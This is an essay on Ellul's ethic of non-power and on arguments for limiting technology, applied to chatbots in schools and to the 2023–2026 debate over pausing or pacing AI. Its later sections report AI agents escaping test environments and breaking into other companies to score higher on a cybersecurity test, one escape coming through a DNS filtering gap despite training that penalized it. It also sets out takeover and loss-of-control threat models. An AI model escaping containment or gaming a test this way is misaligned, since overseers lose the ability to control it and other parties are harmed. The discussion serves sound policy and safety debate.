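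In *Ellul, nuclear weapons, and generative AI*, Greenhalgh quotes a passage on the atomic bomb from a 1948 book by Ellul. Ellul writes that people could have decided not to use the bomb, but they asked only who would control it and whether to use nuclear power for war or for peace. He says nobody asked whether it was good or evil to start down that path. Greenhalgh allows for some exaggeration, and for the differences between chatbots and bombs. His modest conclusion, which seems right, is that a technology's existence does not justify it ethically, and that people who argue from its existence should say what harm it does and why it is worth using anyway.

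The teacher therefore can't count the school's purchase of the chatbot as a reason to use it, but she may have other reasons. A boy who arrived from Ukraine in March could follow the chapter on the revolutions of 1848 if the chatbot put it into simpler English. That would serve the boy, and she has no obvious ground for refusing it under Ellul's test.

Grading is more difficult. Greenhalgh (2025), in *Ellulian provocations for educational technology and higher education*, draws three questions from Ellul: which problems people should solve, who should solve them, and whether solving problems is always good. Grading thirty essays takes up the teacher's whole Sunday, which looks like a problem, but reading them is also how she discovers that half the class mistakenly thinks the French Revolution ended the monarchy for good. If the chatbot grades them, she might get her Sunday back without finding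 this out. But she may have small children who already see too little of her. Ellul would tell her that saving time is not a sufficient reason to use the chatbot, though he might approve of what she wants the time for.

A person who uses a chatbot freely must be able to do without it. Greenhalgh refuses to use generative AI in his own work, although it impresses him. After hearing a podcast guest describe the thrill of solving problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, he went to his office and converted his old Twitter archive by hand for use in a journaling app. He objects to the extractive way companies train the models, to their release without enough reflection, and to the insistence that everyone must use them. He wouldn't necessarily oppose a model trained carefully and with consent, for specific circumstances, and imposed on nobody.

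This is close to what Ellul means by making technique a means again. Greenhalgh can say what would change his mind, so his refusal isn't a taboo. Another teacher could accept his conditions and decide that her school's chatbot met them, though it would probably fail the last one if the school made everybody use it.

The history teacher's own refusal would also leave her with much of the work that AI has created. Greenhalgh complains that teachers bear the burden of adapting to a world that big technology companies have made. Even if the history teacher doesn't use a chatbot, she will still have students who use one at home, and she will have to decide what to do about homework.

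Conflict gives her the most definite guidance, because disagreement is part of historians' work. Greenhalgh argues that chatbots offer an answer for people to unite around and show little of the dispute behind it, whereas Wikipedia lets readers see an article's history and its editors' arguments. His main example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, where people decided, out of users' sight, what would count as truth. Grok's instructions told it to provide "truthful and based insights", where "based" is internet slang for being unafraid of giving offense. After an update that Musk said would make it more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler.

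Greenhalgh says good history teaching trains students to think like historians, so the teacher shouldn't let a chatbot settle the causes of the First World War for them. His argument is a stronger objection to that use than to the chatbot itself. He concedes that he has no hands-on experience with these models, and a chatbot will set out three rival explanations if a student asks. A class could compare the chatbot's account with those of two historians and look for what it left out.

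Conflict also includes disagreeing openly with colleagues, so if she thinks the purchase was a mistake, she should say so at the staff meeting instead of quietly leaving the program closed. The school might then offer her a seat on its AI committee. Rognon reports that Ellul advised Christians to get involved where society doesn't want them and withdraw where it wants them only to lend respectability. She would have to find out whether the committee could reject a product or only recommend ways of using it.

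Transgression comes up when the students start cheating. The school will probably buy software to detect essays written by AI, and some students will find other software to disguise them, an example of Larsen's law within a single semester. The teacher could break the cycle by ignoring the detector and talking to each student for ten minutes about their essay. This would be slow, and she would have to defend it by saying that she wants to know what they think. But what counts as transgression depends on where she works. If her colleagues all despise AI, refusing it breaks no rule, and using it to help the Ukrainian boy might take more courage.

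Greenhalgh's own conduct is similarly mixed. He refuses to use generative AI for his own work, but he has approved and encouraged classes about it in his department because he believes that if it is here, people should teach about it. These positions are consistent, since a person can teach about generative AI without using it to write their lectures.

Ellul would accept such differences. Rognon explains that Ellul believed God commands each person individually, so he thought no Christian could judge another for acting differently. Two teachers at the same school could both follow his ethic, one using the chatbot and the other refusing it, as long as neither did so because it was fast, new, or what everyone else was doing. But students who have both teachers need to know whether they may use it for homework. The principal has to write one rule for both classes, and Ellul's ethic gives her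 very little help because he didn't want to write rules.

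## Secular arguments for limits: Jonas, Illich and Joy

The philosopher Hans Jonas, the social critic Ivan Illich and the computer scientist Bill Joy also argued that people should leave some technical possibilities unused. Unlike Ellul, they wanted rules and did not base their arguments on the life of Jesus, so a government could adopt their proposals whatever its citizens' religious beliefs.

### Jonas: giving more weight to bad predictions

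Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught in New York, begins with a change in what human beings can do. In *Technology and Responsibility*, he argues that all earlier ethics assumed that the human condition stays the same, that people can readily work out what is good for them, and that their actions and responsibilities do not reach far. A medieval carpenter who built a bad staircase could hurt the family in the house, but engineers who bury nuclear waste can harm people in the distant future.

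Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, adds two premises. People's power to change the world now exceeds their ability to foresee the results, so they will often face conflicting predictions. The possible losses are also greater than the possible gains, because nothing could make up for the extinction of humanity, whereas people who forgo an improvement are about as well off as before. He concludes that when so much is at stake, a prediction of disaster should weigh more than a prediction of benefit.

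Jonas holds that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", an imperative quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004). The word "genuine" extends the rule beyond survival, so a government that kept everyone docile with drugs would break it even if nobody died.

Jonas still has to explain why there should be human beings in the future, since people who never exist cannot complain. According to Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas thought only metaphysics could answer this, by deriving what ought to be from what is. Many philosophers reject this kind of derivation. Someone who does can still follow the rule out of concern for their grandchildren, though that concern may not extend to people living in ten thousand years.

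Jonas also thinks that people should cultivate fear, because they notice what they value when they imagine losing it. He says they "ought" to fear for future generations, though it is odd to demand an emotion. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, argues that this demand goes beyond calling such fear fitting, useful or a sign of good character.

Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's defense of people who sound the alarm: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be very unjust to mock them later because things had turned out well. That is fair, but if people heed a warning and nothing happens, they can't easily tell whether they prevented a disaster or whether none was coming.

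The standard objection to Jonas's rule is that it can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a laboratory wants to release a new kind of wheat. One scientist predicts that it will spread and ruin other crops, and another predicts famine without it. Both predictions are bad, so a rule that favors bad predictions gives no reason to choose one over the other. Ellul's advice about uncertain innovations has a similar problem.

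Jonas can reply that his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, or to what makes life human, and a failed wheat crop is neither. This removes most of the difficulty, but it doesn't help when both choices might lead to a catastrophe of that size. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, might start a terrible pandemic or produce the vaccine that stops one. People then have to estimate which outcome is more likely, which Jonas had hoped to spare them because they are so bad at it.

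Like Ellul, Jonas asks people to hold back voluntarily from using their power. But he bases this restraint on foresight rather than Christ's example, so his argument applies only while there is a danger. If engineers proved that a machine could never harm future generations, Jonas's imperative would permit them to build it, but Ellul would still ask what it was for.

Jonas and Ellul also differ over who should impose limits. Jonas feared that voters would not accept sacrifices for the sake of distant generations, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might have to impose them, if necessary by deceiving the public. Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. A kinder interpretation is that he raised the prospect of tyranny to frighten people into changing while they still had a choice. Ellul could not have accepted such a government, however good its purposes, because it would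 use the kind of power that Jesus refused in the desert.

### Illich: a car that goes less than five miles an hour

Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was a Catholic priest who ran a research center in Cuernavaca, Mexico. He reluctantly withdrew from Church service after the Vatican banned the center, according to Cayley's *Ivan Illich*. He then turned his attention to modern institutions such as schools and hospitals, which he believed were descended from the Church. His argument for limiting them does not depend on his faith.

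In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) uses "tool" almost as broadly as Ellul uses "technique", so a school system and a power drill both count as tools. He claims that each tool serves its purpose better as it grows to its natural scale, but that growth beyond that scale first defeats the purpose and then threatens society. New owners or managers can't prevent this, he argues, because the tool's size causes the damage. He concludes that a community should decide politically how large and powerful its tools may become.

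Illich's first example is medicine. Around 1913, he says, a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. By the mid-1950s, in his account, medicine had passed a second watershed and was creating new kinds of disease, such as infections with drug-resistant microbes. He didn't insist on the exact years. But doctors have become much better at treating heart disease and childhood leukemia since the 1950s, so if medicine has a second watershed, he put it too early for much of what doctors do.

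In *Energy and Equity*, Illich (1973) estimates that the typical American man devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. These include the time he spends driving, sitting in traffic and parking, and the time he works to pay for the car, gasoline, insurance, tolls and taxes. He travels 7,500 miles a year, which works out to about 4.7 miles an hour.

At an average of 30 miles an hour, he would spend only 250 hours driving, so most of the 1,600 hours must go to paying for the car and waiting in it. Illich adds that American society spends 28 percent of its time on traffic, compared with 3 to 8 percent in countries without a transport industry.

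By Illich's own figures, though, the car is still faster than walking. He puts a walker's speed at three to four miles an hour, so 1,600 hours on foot would cover at most 6,400 miles. On a bicycle, which he preferred, a person riding at ten miles an hour could cover the 7,500 miles in 750 hours and would have far less to pay for.

The result also depends on wages. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,600 hours go to earning money for the car. A man paid twice as much needs only 500, and his speed rises to nearly seven miles an hour. This makes the figure weaker evidence against cars in general, but it supports another of Illich's claims, that fast transport most benefits people who are already the best off.

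His better argument is that people drive 7,500 miles a year partly because cars have moved the places they need farther apart. Once a region has ambulances, it can put its clinic beyond the few miles that a parent could carry a sick child. Illich writes that vehicles "create remoteness which they alone can shrink". He calls this a radical monopoly, in which one type of product leaves people no other way to meet a need. Even if no carmaker has an ordinary monopoly, cars have a radical one when nobody can safely walk to the shops.

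This is why Illich wanted political limits and did not rely on individuals to give up their cars. "Many more people are against cars than are against driving them," he observed. A driver who objects to traffic doesn't think his own car makes much difference, and if he sells it he still lives in a city built for drivers.

Illich put the threshold for transport at about 15 miles an hour. The car calculation doesn't establish that number, and he admitted there was little research on how much time whole societies spend on travel. He didn't want experts to set the limit, though. Researchers could identify the range in which the harm begins, and each community would then decide how much hurry and inequality it would accept in exchange for speed. He expected "temporary agreements" that people would keep adjusting, and he thought no despot could force people to make the necessary sacrifices.

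The principal with two history teachers could use this procedure. The staff might count the hours the chatbot saves on lesson plans and subtract the hours they now spend on suspected cheating. They could agree to keep the chatbot out of homework until the summer and reconsider then.

Illich and Ellul both think that means have turned into ends, and both distrust remedies that add more of what caused the problem. Illich also praises austerity, which he understands, following Thomas Aquinas, as a virtue that gives up only those enjoyments that distract from or destroy personal relations. Ellul wanted something close to this when he and Charbonneau called for an ascetic city.

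But Illich bases his limits on a measured threshold, while Ellul bases his on the conduct of Jesus. Someone who sells his car because its effective speed is 4.7 miles an hour is still judging it by efficiency, and a manufacturer could persuade him to buy another by making it cheaper. Ellul also believed that technology's good and bad effects are inseparable at any scale, so he would not have trusted a tool merely because it was small. Illich can partly answer the objection about efficiency, because he also wanted limits for the sake of justice and self-directed work. He thought even a clean, free and very fast bus system would weaken people's ability to get around by themselves.

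Illich called a tool convivial if its user controls it and it increases the user's independence. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that AI can be convivial when people use it as a tool for specific problems, but not when it is an agent that makes decisions for them. They would therefore give priority to "tool AI", such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

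This line between tools and agents does not quite match Illich's. A chatbot that only answers questions would have a radical monopoly if employers rejected every application written without it. An agent that fills in a blind man's benefit forms, on his instructions, could make him less dependent on other people. O'Neill and his coauthors also distrust agents because agents might deceive people or escape human control, but that is an argument about danger and would hold even if agents made their users more independent.

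Their proposal to cap the energy that data centers use, or the computing power that goes into AI, is closer to Illich's speed limit, as is what they call collective self-limitation, in which communities deliberate democratically about what is enough. To set the cap, somebody would have to count the hours people spend checking AI's work, correcting it and earning the money to pay for it, as well as the hours it saves, as Illich did for the car.

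### Joy: giving up dangerous knowledge

Bill Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when he published his 20,000-word essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired magazine. Joy (2000) dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference. The essay made the news, as Markoff (2000) reported, because an industry leader was asking scientists to step back from advances that might threaten the human species.

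Joy compares nuclear weapons with the newer fields of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a huge industrial effort. In the newer fields, Joy argues, knowledge and ordinary equipment may be enough, so a small group could cause harm on a scale that once required a state. The products might also copy themselves, so a single mistake or attack could keep spreading. Because he does not trust any defense to work in time, he concludes that people should relinquish the most dangerous research, which means limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

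Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments are inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He argued that a broad ban would deprive sick and poor people of great benefits and, worse, drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would become the experts. But he accepted relinquishment on a small scale, such as giving up devices that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

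Kurzweil's claim of inevitability repeats Gabor's law, and his own exception counts against it. If guidelines can keep engineers from building one kind of device, then people will not inevitably build everything they can. He could reply that he meant whole fields, not particular devices. In that case, he and Joy disagree mainly about how much to give up and whether anyone can separate the dangerous part of a field from the rest.

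The worry about underground research is more serious, because Joy was mainly afraid of small groups, and the scientists who give up a line of work voluntarily will tend to be the careful ones. But small groups usually rely on techniques that well-funded laboratories have developed and published, so restraint in those laboratories could delay the small groups too. Proposals for an AI pause also raise the question of how long such a delay would last.

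Joy's relinquishment resembles non-power more closely than Jonas's rule or Illich's speed limit does. He asked the few people able to acquire a power, himself included, to decline it. But his argument rests on catastrophic risk, so it covers far less than Ellul's ethic. It gives the partners in a doctors' practice no reason to leave their timing program switched off. Joy also wanted humanity to refuse so that it would survive, whereas Jesus, as Ellul understands him, kept refusing power even when it meant his death.

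### Whether a non-believer can practice non-power

Ellul asks people to leave a power unused even where nobody predicts a disaster and no tool has passed its threshold. His friend Bernard Charbonneau is the best test of whether someone can do that without believing in God, because he was an agnostic who agreed with most of Ellul's criticism of technique.

Ellul and Charbonneau agreed above all about freedom. Daniel Cérézuelle, who compares them in the Ellul Forum (2019), explains that they thought freedom existed only when people acted against the pressures on them. Neither tried to prove that people are free or to define freedom in the abstract. Ellul gave the example of a long weekend in France, when three million drivers rush to the highways, each saying that he is free when he takes the car. Charbonneau thought he owed his own sense of freedom to Christianity, but allowed that people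 such as Socrates might have reached it without the Bible.

So an agnostic can have a reason to refuse a power, either because having it would make him less free or because using it would make someone else less free. The two friends disagreed about whether people could keep refusing such powers without God.

Christian Roy, a historian who translated both men into English, describes the disagreement in the same issue. It concerned *The End of Providence*, a 1972 book by the Bavarian writer Carl Amery, which argued that people should face the ecological crisis as though nobody, divine or human, would rescue them from its consequences. Ellul wrote that he readily subscribed to Amery's ethic, but that it "has no chance of being born", because people who have lost Christianity lack a positive motive for it. He thought that telling people who had no hope that no one would help them could only push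 them toward collective suicide.

Ellul was also describing what kept him going. Ferraz opens his thesis with a sentence in which Ellul adds the conviction that God accompanies humanity throughout its history to his picture of a world without exit.

Charbonneau quoted with approval the passage that Ellul found dispiriting. He agreed that people would not make the necessary sacrifices out of immediate self-interest, and he said that "faith alone" could impose such asceticism, though he meant faith in the meaning and necessity of the task. He expected change to come very gradually, through many conflicts and compromises, and he thought people should start from where they stood, whatever the odds.

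Roy suggests that Charbonneau was "arguably more Ellulian than Ellul himself" on this point, since Ellul taught that *espérance* begins only when people lose their ordinary expectations. But when Ellul's expectations failed, he trusted that God might yet act, while Charbonneau had only work that he thought worth doing.

Ellul predicted that such an ethic has no chance, but Charbonneau's life is evidence against this. He began arguing for limits in the 1930s and was still writing near the end of his life, although readers often ignored his books when they first came out. Ellul could answer that one stubborn man's example shows little about a whole society, especially when that man admitted that he relied on a Christian inheritance. Charbonneau himself had doubts, and thought it possible that man is "made for dreaming of freedom but not made for living it."

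Belief in God has not reliably produced restraint either. In *Theology and Technique*, Ellul discusses the charge that Christianity removed the old limits on technique by teaching that forests and rivers are not gods, which left people free to use them as they liked. He blamed impulses from outside Christianity that entered soon after the Reformation. Roy disagrees and traces the drive for mastery to the time of Charlemagne, when theologians began to value the mechanical arts as a way of recovering the power Adam had before the Fall. If Roy is right, many sincere Christians spent centuries expanding human power, believing they were doing God's work.

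Ellul would say that they followed Christendom, not the Gospel. But in that case the faith that sustains non-power is rare among Christians, perhaps no more common than Charbonneau's persistence is among agnostics. On this evidence, Ellul is wrong to say that refusal needs God to last, although faith may well make refusal easier for those who have it.

An agnostic can't easily keep the whole ethic. Charbonneau's love of freedom could lead him to turn down the chance to rule other people for their own good, as Jesus did in the desert. It gives him much less reason to let himself be killed when he could fight back, since death would end his freedom. Ellul thinks Jesus let himself be killed because that is what God is like, and someone who doesn't believe in God would need a different reason to do so.

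## The case for pausing or slowing AI, and the case against

The campaign to restrain AI is the closest successor to Joy's call to give up dangerous research. Some campaigners want a pause, which is a halt to some or all development of more capable AI, for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. Others want pacing, or deliberately slowing development without stopping it. By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were themselves asking for pacing. Like Joy, all these people argue for restraint because they think the technology is dangerous, so unlike Ellul, they would lift the restraint once they thought AI was safe.

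### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter signed by Elon Musk and others. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

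They also said, according to the copy of the letter in the Longterm Wiki, that developers should build stronger systems only once they were confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and that more powerful systems should require more confidence. This test fits poorly with a six-month pause, because if nobody had reached that confidence by the autumn, developers who took the test seriously would have had to keep waiting, perhaps for years.

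No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Other researchers tried to tie a pause to evidence. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers stop when tests found dangerous capabilities in a model. In a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to verify a slowdown,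 which did not require better models. Three years later, AI workers were complaining that nobody had done this.

### Prohibition until superintelligence is safe

In October 2025 the same institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially every mental task. Its signatories would lift the ban only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In the institute's own polling, 64 percent of people agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo.

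The ban has no end date, so it avoids the awkwardness of the six-month limit. Lifting it would require public consent as well as safety, so voters could still reject superintelligence after scientists had approved it. Work on other AI, such as programs that read X-rays, could continue. The boundary is hard to find because developers don't know exactly how capable a model will be before they train it. A government enforcing the ban would therefore have to stop them some way short of superintelligence, and people who agree on the ban may not agree on how far short.

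Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most alarming reason for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals a system will end up with. They think a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from people's would kill everyone in the course of achieving them.

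They therefore want an international ban covering computer chips as well as research. As a cautious threshold, they suggest that nobody should run more than eight of 2024's most advanced chips without international monitoring. They also think governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data center if diplomacy fails.

### Asking for brakes

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment. They reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

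A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it at the start of August. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI might speed up AI research until nobody could understand or control the results. They also said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

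The open letter from frontier lab employees, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asks only that the US government support an international effort to work out the technical methods and forms of oversight that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

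The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but left open whether anyone should use it. This made the statement easy to sign, even for a company trying to move quickly. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would have to control its pace. The request was still sensible, because a government that wanted to slow AI down across several countries would need some way of knowing what was running in other people's data centers.

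It would also need to decide what slowing down involves. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because governments could adjust the speed to what institutions can handle, but he complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

### Legislated checks without a general pause

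Amodei has said more than most of his competitors about what he would put into law. In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he outlined legislation based on five principles.

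Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarizes the proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) when training or internal use begins, and not only before they sell it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
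- Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency would stop models that passed set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days to restrain recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

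A wait of this kind is much milder than a pause, because the company can keep researching with its older model. Suppose the older model would take 120 days to help build a successor and the new one would take 90. During a 14-day wait, the older model does 12 percent of the work and the new one then finishes the rest, so the job takes about 94 days instead of 90. With a 60-day wait, it would take 105 days.

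But if the new model could build a successor in only 10 days, the job would take about 23 days with a 14-day wait and 65 with a 60-day wait. The rule delays progress only a little while each model is slightly better than the last, but a great deal if improvement suddenly speeds up. That suits Amodei's purpose well, but it also means that a 14-day wait would do little to slow the present pace.

He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

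On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the pair's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match what people want, "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This is a better argument for prohibition than for pacing, since more time to improve alignment would not remove the danger. Yet Parekh finds no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in Altman and Brockman's essay.

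### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has also stopped some of its own work. Altman said in July that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced it to pause training. On August 18 the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which announced a slowdown because of the break-in and early signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk rules.

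Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI said it was securing its research systems, extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research.

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards but did not abandon the model.

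A second halt followed in September. On September 20 an agent assigned to look up information escaped its test environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes that reached staff within another three. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models and running them with tools, while ChatGPT stayed open to the public.

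*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." According to 北京商报, OpenAI closed the gap at two layers. It decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. It also did not rule out pausing again as its models became more capable.

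So a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its competitors, and can make useful repairs in the meantime. This doesn't show that it could stop for a year. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, a decision Amodei wants an agency to make. The most worrying detail is that, by OpenAI's account, the training already penalized this sort of escape. Engineers can close a gap in a filter in a few days, but they may need much longer to find out why a model still does what it was trained not to do.

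### The argument they share

People who want restraint, from Yudkowsky to Amodei, make roughly the same argument: AI could do severe harm, safety work is behind capability work, a delay would give safety researchers time to catch up, and governments or companies can get rivals to accept the delay too. The argument fails if any of these claims is false, but different proposals emphasize different claims.

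The case for prohibition depends most on the claim that safety is far behind. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small by choosing well, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a lot to prove, because they must show that present methods would almost certainly lead to disaster. The Statement on Superintelligence is easier to defend. Its signatories need to show only that scientists have not agreed that superintelligence can be built safely, which is plainly true, and that the possible harm is large enough to justify making builders wait for such agreement. This argument resembles Jonas's rule about bad predictions, but adds scientific agreement as the test for ending the wait.

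The employees' statement depends on the claim that rivals can be held to an agreement. Its signatories say the necessary tools do not yet exist, so they are asking the government to help make this possible. If nobody can tell whether a foreign laboratory is complying, better tools for slowing American laboratories would not produce the international pacing the signatories want.

Amodei proposes short delays, so his argument depends on a short delay being useful. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because present models are "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment researchers. The September escape partly supports him, since OpenAI learned something from it that it could hardly have learned from a 2023 model. But if researchers need twenty years to solve alignment, two more will not be enough, and Amodei would then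 have to either stop, as he has promised, or keep building something he believes is unsafe.

There is now more evidence that safety work is behind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The employees may be mistaken, but unlike most critics, they have seen those models.

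It is less clear how severe the harm would be. After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a disaster would justify a good deal of caution, but it would be much less severe than everyone dying. Someone who expects such an attack but doubts that everyone will die has reason to support Amodei's checks but not the ban on owning nine chips.

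### What delay would cost

Delaying AI could lead to preventable deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If AI would have cured it, delaying that cure by a year would lead to millions of deaths among people who had no say in the decision.

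Supporters of restraint can reply with the same arithmetic. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 800. Even if AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, that threshold would rise only to about one in 130. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

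The reply works only if the danger is real and a year's delay would reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has no reason to accept the delay. But anyone who thinks the chance is at least a few percent, and that researchers would use the time well, probably should.

What we lose by slowing down also depends on which work stops. Under the October statement, companies could keep working on medical AI that fell short of superintelligence, and under Amodei's proposals they could keep training frontier models. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, even recommends pacing to people who want AI sooner, on the principle that slower development goes more smoothly and so ends up faster. That could be right if a serious accident would otherwise lead frightened governments to shut down far more than they needed to. But a country that slows down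 could also just get advanced AI later.

### Rivals who continue

A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A skeptic in Scientific American thought agreement was hopeless even within the United States, saying "Elon Musk would never slow down." Amodei most fears that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI against everyone else. Leicht thinks that even if everyone stopped, it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position.

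Part of this objection is an argument for binding everyone. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Musk backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal, although approving of a slowdown is much easier than slowing down. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

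China is the harder case. Amodei wants the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. But the size of that lead is uncertain, and it allows only a limited delay. China's leaders may also wonder why they should help preserve it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer more directly that if whoever builds superintelligence dies along with everyone else, neither China nor Anthropic gains anything by getting there first. Only ignorance would then keep the race going, and governments could end it by persuading each other of the danger. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts its premise, but a government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence and dominating the world with it may still take the risk.

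### Who would control the brakes

Enforcing a pause requires someone with the power to find out what other people are computing and stop them. Whoever has that power could use it to silence critics, protect friends or keep a useful technology for themselves. A pause would also leave the most capable models, including some the public has never seen, with the companies that already have them. Supporters of openly published AI models worry about this sort of concentration. In July 2026 they issued a letter defending a tradition of learning from existing technologies and improving them. Anthropic did not sign, and soon afterwards it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on openly published models.

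The race also concentrates control. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions for everyone, and still only a few companies can train a frontier model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks an unregulated race among them is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he doesn't want Amodei, whose company is winning it, to set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design.

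Amodei's November proposals address some of this. He wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. States could pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI could still sue a company that had followed the rules. Parekh thinks the plan comes close to a license to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

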